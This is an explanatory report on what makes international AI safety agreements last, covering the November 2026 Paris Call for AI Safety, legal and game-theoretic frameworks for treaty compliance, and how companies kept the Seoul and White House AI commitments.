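# What makes international AI agreements last: owners, review schedules and incentives

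## What separates a declaration from a working mechanism

International AI agreements are texts in which governments, often with companies, set out how they intend to develop, test or govern artificial intelligence (AI). Most date from 2023 or later. They range from summit statements a few pages long to a single treaty, and few have a permanent office to support them. Some have led to institutions that still do regular work, while for others it is hard to name anything that happened after the summit closed. Much of the difference seems to depend on practical matters, such as who is responsible for acting and who would notice if nobody did.

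### The Paris Call for AI Safety

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company executives, researchers and civil society representatives, some in Paris and some by video. The meeting followed up on contacts between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June, and ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color described in detail the communiqué from the Élysée, the French president's office.

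Governments, developers and researchers agreed to set up a common framework for assessing and managing the risks of the most advanced models. They are to build on existing arrangements, including the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the government institutes that test such models. Evaluators would focus mainly on malicious use, in cyberattacks or in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in one public repository.

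They promised to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents. They will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. Under the Call, developers are to tell the public what their systems can do, where they fall short and which risks they know of. They are also to let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, build in ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight. Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

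The French presidency presented the Call as the first declaration to gather company commitments to a coordinated international response. That description is generous, because companies had already promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to write safety frameworks, according to Transformer's *Leaked*, an article on the next summit's draft statement.

Six governments signed on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia), as did civil society organisations including LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. The Turkish newspaper Sabah, in *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), took the names of the companies and organisations from the Canadian Prime Minister's Office.

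Some governments took part in the meeting without signing the declaration. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists the leaders of the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone as participants, along with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, but none of their governments as signatories. Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, includes Japan among the early endorsers, though the other two lists do not. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that the Prime Minister joined the call and pointed to the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute, but does not mention signing. Macron's own post that day, reproduced by NDTV (2026), claimed commitments "from everyone", which the signatures do not support. The Chinese government, Google and Meta were also missing from the signatories, as BetaKit noted in *Government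 of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Two weeks later, in a video message to a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Macron put the count at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, dpa-AFX reported. The number of governments had tripled, while the number of companies had risen from ten to eleven, if by "AI leaders" he meant the heads of companies. He also argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the Call's principles.

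None of this settles who will do the work. The Lebanese news site Libnanews (2026) reported that the Élysée's communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions regime. ABC Color's account of it mentions no office responsible for building the repository or receiving the alerts. In that account, the closest thing to an owner is the International Network, which supplies work that the signatories can draw on. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement's content but that it would never work without "teeth" and regulators to follow up.

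### Declarations, commitments and mechanisms

Martin-Bariteau's complaint depends on the distinction between a declaration and a commitment, which press reports on summits often blur. A *declaration* is a joint political text that states aims or intentions and creates no legal duty. A *commitment* is a promise, binding or not, to do a specific act that an observer can later check. A declaration may contain many commitments or none. In the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from the Paris AI Action Summit in February, participants recognised a need to "enhance our shared knowledge on the impacts of AI in the job market", but no observer could show that a government had failed to recognise a need. The developers' promise in the Paris Call to let independent experts evaluate their models is closer to a commitment, because an expert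 can ask for access and see whether it is granted.

A *mechanism* is a standing arrangement of people, procedure and dates for acting on a commitment without a fresh political decision each time. It need not be large or new. When the French government founded INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, it cited the priorities of the Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the European Union had adopted in May 2024. According to Finyear's *IA : création de l'INESIA*, the government created no new legal entity. It put two existing offices in charge, the general secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises, and told them to pool the work of four existing technical bodies. Named officials could then commission tests without waiting for another summit.

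At the international level, too, a mechanism can sit within any of several types of institution. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts international institutions into formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization; smaller treaty bodies and secretariats; and informal groupings, such as the G7. The small office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention belongs to the second group.

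Reports on AI diplomacy often fail to distinguish durable arrangements from effective ones. An arrangement is *durable* if it still operates after the government, host or official that launched it has left. It is *effective* if it leads states or companies to act differently than they would have without it. Effectiveness is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the arrangement. The French government cited the Seoul Declaration as its reason for founding INESIA, but it might have founded such an institute anyway, since several other countries already had one.

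The developers' duties in the Paris Call have the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing reports on their models' capabilities and risks long before November 2026. If they continue, they will meet the duty to inform the public, and this duty will have changed nothing. The repository could make a difference. According to Global News, its standard format should let readers compare different companies' models. A company has little reason to make that comparison easy unless its rivals do too.

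A body can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A secretariat can hold annual meetings for decades while its members behave just as they would have without it. An agreement can also lead a government to change a policy in time for a summit, then lapse a year later.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Duncan Snidal, sets out a standard way for political scientists and lawyers to describe how law-like an agreement is. It treats legalization as a matter of degree along three dimensions.

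*Obligation* is how far a rule legally binds the parties, so that they must answer for their conduct under international law. It is lowest when the parties state outright that they intend no legal effect. *Precision* is how unambiguously a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. If a rule is very imprecise, nobody can tell whether a given act complies. *Delegation* is how much authority the parties have given a third party to implement, interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and perhaps to make further rules. It is highest when a court can issue judgments that bind the parties, and lowest when the parties only talk among themselves.

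The three vary independently, so the scheme is more useful than the usual contrast between binding and non-binding texts. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, 35 states from both Cold War blocs and the neutral countries agreed on principles for security in Europe. They explicitly made it ineligible for registration as a treaty, so its obligation was low. Yet its confidence-building section was quite precise, with 21 days' notice for military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops, which any general staff could check.

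The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law has nearly the reverse profile. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. By 11 February 2025 the convention had thirteen signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Obligation is high for a state that ratifies it, but precision is much lower because the articles mostly state general principles and let each party choose its own measures.

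Delegation can also exist on its own. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of experts with a mandate from the General Assembly. Its second thematic brief, published on 22 November 2026, advised countries that they could adapt openly available models to local needs and did not have to rely on the most advanced ones, as Xinhua reported in *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel did not need a new summit text to write the brief, and no government has to act on it.

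Some governments want much more delegation than that. In September 2026, twenty countries, including Canada and Germany, proposed at the UN General Assembly that member states explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that US President Donald Trump told the assembly the same day that his country rejected any global scheme to control AI. The twenty countries' statement is low on all three dimensions because it is a non-binding request to explore creating a body.

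In the declaration of the New Delhi summit of February 2026, dozens of countries called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. AFP reported in *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) that critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public. Both the United States and China backed it, probably because it asked little of them.

Under this scheme, the Paris Call has low obligation, since it is non-binding, and almost no delegation, since the signatories have agreed only to study a cooperation mechanism. Its precision varies. The list of risks that evaluators should examine is fairly definite, but almost any change would satisfy the promise to "strengthen" internal oversight.

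Low obligation can be useful, though, because it lets companies sign alongside states. Companies cannot ordinarily become parties to a treaty between states, so OpenAI and Mistral AI could not have signed one with Canada and France. *International AI Institutions* adds that US policy has been moving away from treaties and towards non-binding agreements, and that informal norms, which lawyers call soft law, can still have force and be adopted. Martin-Bariteau doubts that this is true in AI, where he thinks voluntary standards have already failed. He wants serious regulation, with regulators who follow up. A voluntary agreement can fund staff to follow up on its promises, but it cannot give them a regulator's legal powers.

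### Five questions for a single promise

The three dimensions classify whole texts. For one promise inside a text, five narrower questions are more practical:

1. What act must happen, and by what date?
2. Who owns it? An *owner* is a named body or office with the job of carrying the commitment forward, and with a mandate, staff and money for it.
3. Who checks, and how often?
4. What follows a failure?
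5. How do the parties renew or change the promise?

The list omits legal force because a voluntary arrangement can have answers to all five questions, and a treaty can lack answers to several.

The public repository is the most concrete promise in the Paris Call, so it is the fairest one to test. The communiqué only partly answers the first question. Signatories are to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in one public place, but ABC Color's account gives no definition of "non-sensitive", and whoever decides what is sensitive will control how much the repository contains. A developer could withhold every unflattering result on security grounds and still comply with the wording. The promise also has no date, and it is unclear which models it covers or whether it extends to tests that a company runs on its own systems.

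The published accounts of the communiqué do not identify a host for the repository. The International Network would be a natural host because its members already run evaluations, but the signatories have not given it the job. Hosting the repository there would also need the consent of Network members that were not among the Call's first signatories, including the United Kingdom and the United States.

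Nobody has the task of checking. Anyone can look at a public repository and judge the entries in it, but to notice a missing entry they need a list of what should be there, and somebody has to draw up that list.

On the fourth question, Libnanews found no sanctions in the communiqué, and BetaKit said it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Macron's idea about market access was still a proposal on 23 November. The Call stays open to new signatories, and the Canadian Prime Minister's Office has said that the list will grow, but adding signatories doesn't change the commitments themselves. Evaluators may well replace their methods within a year, and the signatories have no agreed way to replace the format if they do.

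A complete answer would fit on half a page. In the following version every name and number is invented:

> By 1 March 2027 the signatories publish a reporting template and a definition of sensitive results. From 1 July each developer files its results in a shared repository within 30 days of releasing a model above an agreed capability level. A four-person office at one national AI institute runs the repository, with five years of funding from the signatory governments. Every quarter the office publishes a list of new models and marks those with no results. Once a year a second institute reviews a sample of what developers withheld as sensitive. A developer that is 90 days late must explain the delay publicly, and one that is a year late comes off the list of signatories. The signatories revise the template each autumn by a two-thirds vote, and the repository continues unless they vote to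 close it.

Nothing in this version is legally binding, and the harshest penalty is loss of a title. It would still have been harder to sign, because governments would have had to find money and companies would have had to accept another body's view of what counts as sensitive. The vagueness of the real text may partly explain why so many governments could join within two weeks.

First texts are often vague, as a defender of the Call could point out, and the parties do fill in details later. But that usually takes a person whose job is to circulate a draft and call the next meeting, so the second of the five questions is the most urgent. An owner can then negotiate a date, a check and a penalty, which would otherwise have to wait until heads of government return to the subject.

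### The main AI bodies and texts, 2023 to December 2026

In the table, "host" means the government that held the summit looked after the text but set up no permanent office for it. The figure for the February 2025 statement comes from the signatory list that the Prime Minister of Canada published, which includes China but not the United States or the United Kingdom.

| Body or text | Date | Members or signatories | Legal force | Owner |
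|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct | October 2023 | G7 governments; companies may report | None | OECD, for the reporting scheme |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Host (UK) |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | Host (South Korea, with the UK) |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first | None | Each company |
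| Council of Europe AI convention | Opened September 2024 | 13 signatories by February 2025 | Binding on states that ratify | Council of Europe |
| International Network | First met November 2024 | 9 countries and the EU at first | None | Member institutes jointly |
| Paris AI Action Summit statement | February 2025 | At least 58 states | None | Host (France) |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Created August 2025 | 40 experts | UN mandate; findings do not bind | UN Secretariat |
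| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Dozens of countries, with the US and China | None | Host (India) |
| Joint statement at the UN General Assembly | September 2026 | 20 countries | None | None named |
| Paris Call for AI Safety | 9 November 2026 | 6 governments and 10 companies; 18 and 11 by 23 November | None | None named |
| Bridgetown call for talks on an AI risk framework | 23 November 2026 | UN Secretary-General, addressed to all member states | None | None named |

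## Why voluntary promises between states often change little

The lack of legal force hardly matters for some promises in AI agreements, because nobody gains by breaking them. For others, each party would do best by breaking the promise while everyone else kept it. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, show the difference with small tables of payoffs.

### Two kinds of promise

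Suppose countries A and B must each choose a format for reporting serious AI incidents. If the formats match, each country can use the other's warnings, which is worth 3 to each. If the formats differ, the warnings are useless and each country gets 0. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
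| **A uses format Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Say both governments have announced format X. If A then switches to Y, its payoff falls from 3 to 0. B is in the same position, so both will keep the promise without a court or a penalty. This is a *coordination problem*. The promise is still useful, because without it the two countries might have picked different formats. They may argue for a long time over which format to use, especially if each has already built software for its own, but once they agree, neither has a reason to cheat.

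Suppose each country must choose whether to race ahead or restrain its AI developers, for instance by holding back new models until outside experts have tested them.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two states, A and B, must each choose between restraining their AI development and racing. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing gives A more either way, and B can reason the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, here played only once. A promise to restrain changes none of these numbers. Restraint becomes the better choice only if something else changes them, such as a penalty that takes more than 2 from a state that races, or the prospect of many more dealings with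 the same partner.

One AI agreement can involve both coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas. Under the Paris Call, agreeing on a template for the public repository of test results is mostly a coordination problem. Filing results that make a company's model look dangerous is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, since a company that withholds them while its rivals publish will look safer than they do. Promises to delay a release, or to stop training at some level of capability, raise the same problem. Agreeing on common test methods for the national AI institutes is mostly a matter of coordination.

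Researchers who study environmental agreements call a problem "benign" when the parties want the same thing and increasingly "malign" as their preferences diverge. Most real cases fall somewhere in between. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of that research, gives the ozone layer as an example of a benign problem for the European Community and chloride in shared rivers as a malign one, because the interests of upstream and downstream states differ so much that they struggle to compromise.

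### Is AI development a race of this kind?

Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, describes competition between the United States and China much as the second table does. In its account, the two countries are competing for artificial general intelligence, which would give the winner an advantage its rivals could not match. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes, and the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through an international agreement. Without inspections, neither country could be sure the other was restraining its developers.

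The table also assumes that both countries prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that the great powers' interests allow any such bargain. He accepts that they compete, but argues that the US government needs little from other countries on AI governance because it could use state or federal institutions to change how its own companies develop and deploy AI. If the United States values joint restraint at less than 1, it has no reason to want the agreement, and better enforcement would not help.

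The payoff of 5 for racing alone is questionable too. If the main danger is losing control of an AI system, the country that builds it first would suffer along with everyone else. Suppose the lone racer gets 2 instead of 5. Each country then does best by restraining if the other restrains (3 against 2) and by racing if the other races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this an *assurance game* or stag hunt. In this game, promises to restrain could change a great deal if each side believed the other.

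Which table fits depends on governments' beliefs about AI, which are unsettled. Leicht points to a US plan that sorted countries into three tiers by their access to advanced chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split the European Union, yet he saw little of the hard bargaining he would have expected if governments had understood the chips' value. He also expects priorities to shift during any long negotiation. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on a marginal subject and almost failed once AI became politically important and more senior politicians took over.

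### What high compliance can hide

States seem to keep most of their promises to each other, though they might be expected to break them often if dilemmas were common in international affairs. Other scholars had concluded from this record of compliance that enforcement matters little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept the finding but dispute that conclusion.

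States choose which agreements to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to violate. A high rate of compliance could therefore mean that states keep whatever they promise, or that they promise only what is easy to keep. A school board member would face a similar problem if she judged the effect of budget cuts on school orchestras by counting mistakes at concerts. Suppose she hears few mistakes in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and few in a district that made no cuts. She might conclude that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

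To tell which, an observer needs a measure of difficulty. Downs and colleagues use the *depth of cooperation*, meaning how far an agreement requires its members to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest using the situation at signing, or the trend before it, as the baseline, and admit that both measures are crude.

Their next premise is that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement whenever the parties face something like a prisoner's dilemma. As an agreement demands more, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. They illustrate this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent will hold if a cheater faces two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of endless retaliation can support a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but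 the model is meant to show the overall pattern.

Finally, they find that most real agreements with little enforcement are shallow. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, SALT I, froze the number of land-based missile launchers. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Commitments in trade and European integration became much deeper, and governments strengthened enforcement there as well.

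Some arms agreements fit this pattern less well. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and START cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, yet neither had enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts look deep only when compared with the plans of a Soviet political system that no longer exists. This is more convincing for START, signed months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for the missile treaty of 1987. Downs and colleagues do not claim that deep cooperation always needs enforcement, and they concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

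By their argument, compliance is a poor measure of success for AI commitments. The Paris Call's duty to inform the public, for instance, requires little change from developers that were already publishing safety reports.

### Vague texts and weak capacity

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) is the best-known statement of the view that Downs and colleagues attack. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes think that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They instead assume that states tend to comply, for fairly mundane reasons. Following a rule takes less effort than repeatedly recalculating the national interest. Ministries are used to following rules, and an official who argues for breaking one openly has to do a lot of persuading.

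Chayes and Chayes think that when states fall short of a treaty, they seldom do so deliberately. Often the text is unclear. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required each side to place early-warning radars along the "periphery" of its territory. Some Soviet radars stood as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and lawyers could argue either way about whether they complied. The Soviet Union later built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and eventually admitted that it had broken the treaty. The treaty survived even then, because the radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy missile defences.

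Their second explanation is weak capacity. Governments sign agreements, but the conduct that matters is often that of companies, which a government can control only with laws, trained staff and money. Countries with nuclear industries had agreed not to export sensitive technology to states without nuclear weapons, but inspectors in Iraq found that its weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where export controls were presumably among the strongest in the world. AI agreements face the same problem because a government that promises incident reports has to get them from private developers.

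Chayes and Chayes's third explanation is that states may need years to change an industry, so an early assessment can make an agreement look worse than it is. This also gives them an answer to the charge that agreements are shallow, because a shallow text may be the first of several. The 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution began as a general agreement to cooperate. Protocols added limits on sulphur dioxide in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988. Downs and colleagues would reply that a series like this gets harder to continue as the limits become more demanding.

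The two explanations predict different failures. If Chayes and Chayes are right, breaches should be more common where clauses are vague or governments are poorly staffed, and should decline after someone clarifies the text or sends help. If Downs and colleagues are right, rich and capable states should also break clear rules when cheating pays, and stop when the penalties rise.

Downs and colleagues give several examples of the second pattern. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let the parties convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers weighed nearly 36,000. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 percent heavier than announced. All three navies were able to measure the tonnage of their own ships. In international fisheries, too, the main violators were often developed states that could have afforded to monitor their catches. However,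 Downs and colleagues chose these cases as counterexamples and say they are not typical.

The case of oil tankers is harder to assign to one side. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with little success. They then required separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has the tanks, which supports Chayes and Chayes's emphasis on clear and observable rules. Port authorities could also detain a ship without them, costing its operator about $20,000 a day, which supports Downs and colleagues. The same reform introduced both changes, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

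### States that sign what they already meant to do

Comparing states that joined an agreement with states that did not is an unreliable test of whether the agreement works, because states choose whether to join. If those that join already intended to behave as the agreement requires, they will behave differently from the rest even if the agreement has no effect. Statisticians call this a *selection effect*.

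The standard example is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for everyday international transactions, such as imports. Beth Simmons's *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) found that governments that had accepted the obligation were less likely to impose such restrictions, and attributed some of the difference to the legal commitment. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) also modeled why governments accept the obligation. It concluded that those that accepted were already more likely to comply, and that the treaty itself constrained them much less than a simple comparison with other governments implied.

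Von Stein's correction is difficult to make because no dataset records a government's private intentions. A researcher has to infer them from things like its economic situation and past policies, so the answer depends partly on how well these reflect its intentions.

Companies also choose whether to sign, so those that do may already have been more willing to publish. Suppose that in 2028 the developers that signed the Paris Call are publishing more test results than those that did not. To judge whether the Call contributed, one would need to know how much each group published before November 2026 and whether the signatories' output rose faster afterwards.

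### What 224 studies of treaties found

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched for every quantitative study of the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. They found 224 and pooled the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with two of the largest improvements in social outcomes, including a fall in child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labour.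 They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they don't comply. If so, a treaty can also look worse than it is because of which governments sign it.

The researchers also compared the provisions of treaties outside trade and finance. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, appeared to work better. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no detectable difference. This supports Downs and colleagues, and it counts against the hope that publishing test results will be enough. However, studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force, which fits Chayes and Chayes better. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may change what governments regard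 as normal, before any legal duty applies. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they are already changing course.

These results warrant caution. "No measurable effect" can mean that a treaty failed or that researchers have studied it poorly, and trade flows are easier to measure than torture or the risk of war. To compare such different outcomes, Hoffman and colleagues converted the estimated effects into Z-statistics by dividing each one by its standard error. A tiny effect in a huge sample can therefore score higher than a large effect in a small one.

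The enforcement result also has a selection problem, because governments may accept sanctions clauses mainly where they already intend to cooperate. If so, the effect attributed to the clauses would be due to that intention. Before they had results, the researchers planned to compare treaties by enforcement, so they are less likely to have found the pattern by trying many comparisons. But their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement alongside fines. The later summary gives only sanctions and expulsion as examples, so it offers little evidence on whether public criticism alone would work on an AI developer.

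All of these studies concern treaties. States may make different promises in voluntary texts, so the studies don't establish that voluntary texts do even worse.

### The case for voluntary texts

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, calls informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. A treaty makes a promise more credible by staking the country's reputation on it. Governments often choose an informal agreement because they don't want to make such a visible pledge.

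The most obvious benefit of voluntary agreements is speed. Chayes and Chayes recount that the UN conference on the law of the sea negotiated for more than ten years, after which a new US administration rejected the result. AI models would be replaced several times during a negotiation that long. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, an article on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, names two main disadvantages of treaties: the talks may fail or produce an unworkable text, and treaties are expensive long before they bring any benefit. Voluntary agreements can also include companies, as the Paris Call did.

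Downs and colleagues suspect, however, that large groups tend to cooperate only shallowly. Poirier and Hoffman report weaker effects for treaties negotiated in larger forums, although they call this pattern only suggestive. A voluntary text with sixty signatories may have the same weakness.

States may promise more when no court can rule against them. A government that could face a legal ruling has reason to accept only targets it is sure of meeting. Without that threat, it can accept a harder target and risk missing it. A voluntary agreement might therefore change more than a treaty, even if its members complied less often.

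The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states often choose soft law or leave out monitoring, which makes their own promises less believable. International law offers few ways to enforce a promise, so states might be expected to use all of them. The evidence does not resolve this puzzle. Koremenos (2014) noted that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested the main arguments for keeping some cooperation informal, including Lipson's.

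Researchers have followed up the World Health Organization's voluntary code of practice on recruiting health workers from abroad, adopted in 2010. The code asks countries to discourage active recruitment from poorer countries with severe shortages of doctors and nurses. At least among the rich countries, the situation is close to the second payoff table, because a hospital system that holds back may lose nurses to one that does not. The code reached a worldwide membership without ratification, and it had some depth on paper because it asked rich countries for something they were not already doing in full.

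*Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* covers four high-income countries, where researchers questioned well-informed people eleven months and four years after the code's adoption. Both times, most said the code had directly caused no significant change in policy or regulation. Interviews can miss slow or indirect influence, and there is no binding version of the code for comparison. The researchers explained the result with earlier studies of what makes global health agreements work: members need a reason of their own to comply, some institution has to promote compliance or penalise breaches, and advocacy groups need enough money to keep up the pressure.

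## What became of the AI commitments made since 2023

Many of the AI promises made since 2023 are easier to check than the WHO code because they require companies to publish a document, which anyone can look for and compare with the promise.

### The Seoul company commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, OpenAI, Samsung, the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The companies also agreed to:

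1. assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close each model comes to them;
3. explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds;
4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all;
5. keep investing in their ability to do these things;
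6. assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company;
7. report publicly on all of this, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit;
8. explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in assessing the risks and the framework, if they do at all.

The fourth duty could force a company to abandon a product, but each company sets its own thresholds and can set them high enough that no planned model reaches them. The companies also kept the right to change their approach later if they explained the reasons publicly.

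METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a running list of companies' published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By 14 March 2025, a month after the deadline, the list included frameworks from ten of the sixteen companies, though xAI's was only a draft. Unless METR missed one, at most ten companies published on time.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, applied a stricter test in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It checked whether companies had met every component of the promise, so publishing a framework was not always enough to pass in full. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, says that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Midas Project's press release, which the Journal of Cyber Policy reposted as *New Report from The Midas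 Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that had missed at least one component. Meta and xAI were on METR's list in March, but Mistral was not. The six that fell short may well be the six without a framework on that list, because the other ten match the number that had one.

The UK government kept the list of signatories open. Its page on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that it added companies on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, METR counted twelve signatories with frameworks. Of the other eight, six had published no framework, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Only Nvidia had been added to METR's count since March, so the remaining companies seem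 to have felt little pressure after the deadline.

The most recent count, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers fewer companies. The index assessed nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven of them had signed the Seoul commitments. Five of the seven had published a framework (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), but Mistral and Z.ai still had not. The two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not published one either. The commitments may have made the difference, or companies already inclined to publish a framework may have been more likely to sign.

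Publication is also weak evidence of quality. The institute's reviewers gave xAI a D for its safety framework and Z.ai, which has none, a D-minus. The fourth Seoul duty requires a procedure that links crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment, and the reviewers found none at xAI. According to their own survey answers, Anthropic and Meta have put most of their frameworks into practice.

### The White House commitments

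*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks an earlier set of promises in more detail. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded fifteen companies to accept eight commitments, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect model weights from theft, label AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what their models could do.

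The White House had not defined what would count as keeping these promises, so the researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each quoting the original document. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

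The companies scored 53.3 percent on average, based on documents available by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 percent. Apple signed only about five months before the cut-off, whereas both 2023 groups signed more than fifteen months before it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap between the two 2023 groups is partly a selection effect.

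The scores for individual indicators support that reading. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which a company selling a product would want to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on labelling AI-generated content, but half of them received the points automatically because they did not make models that produce sound or images. The eight that made such models still averaged 83.9 percent.

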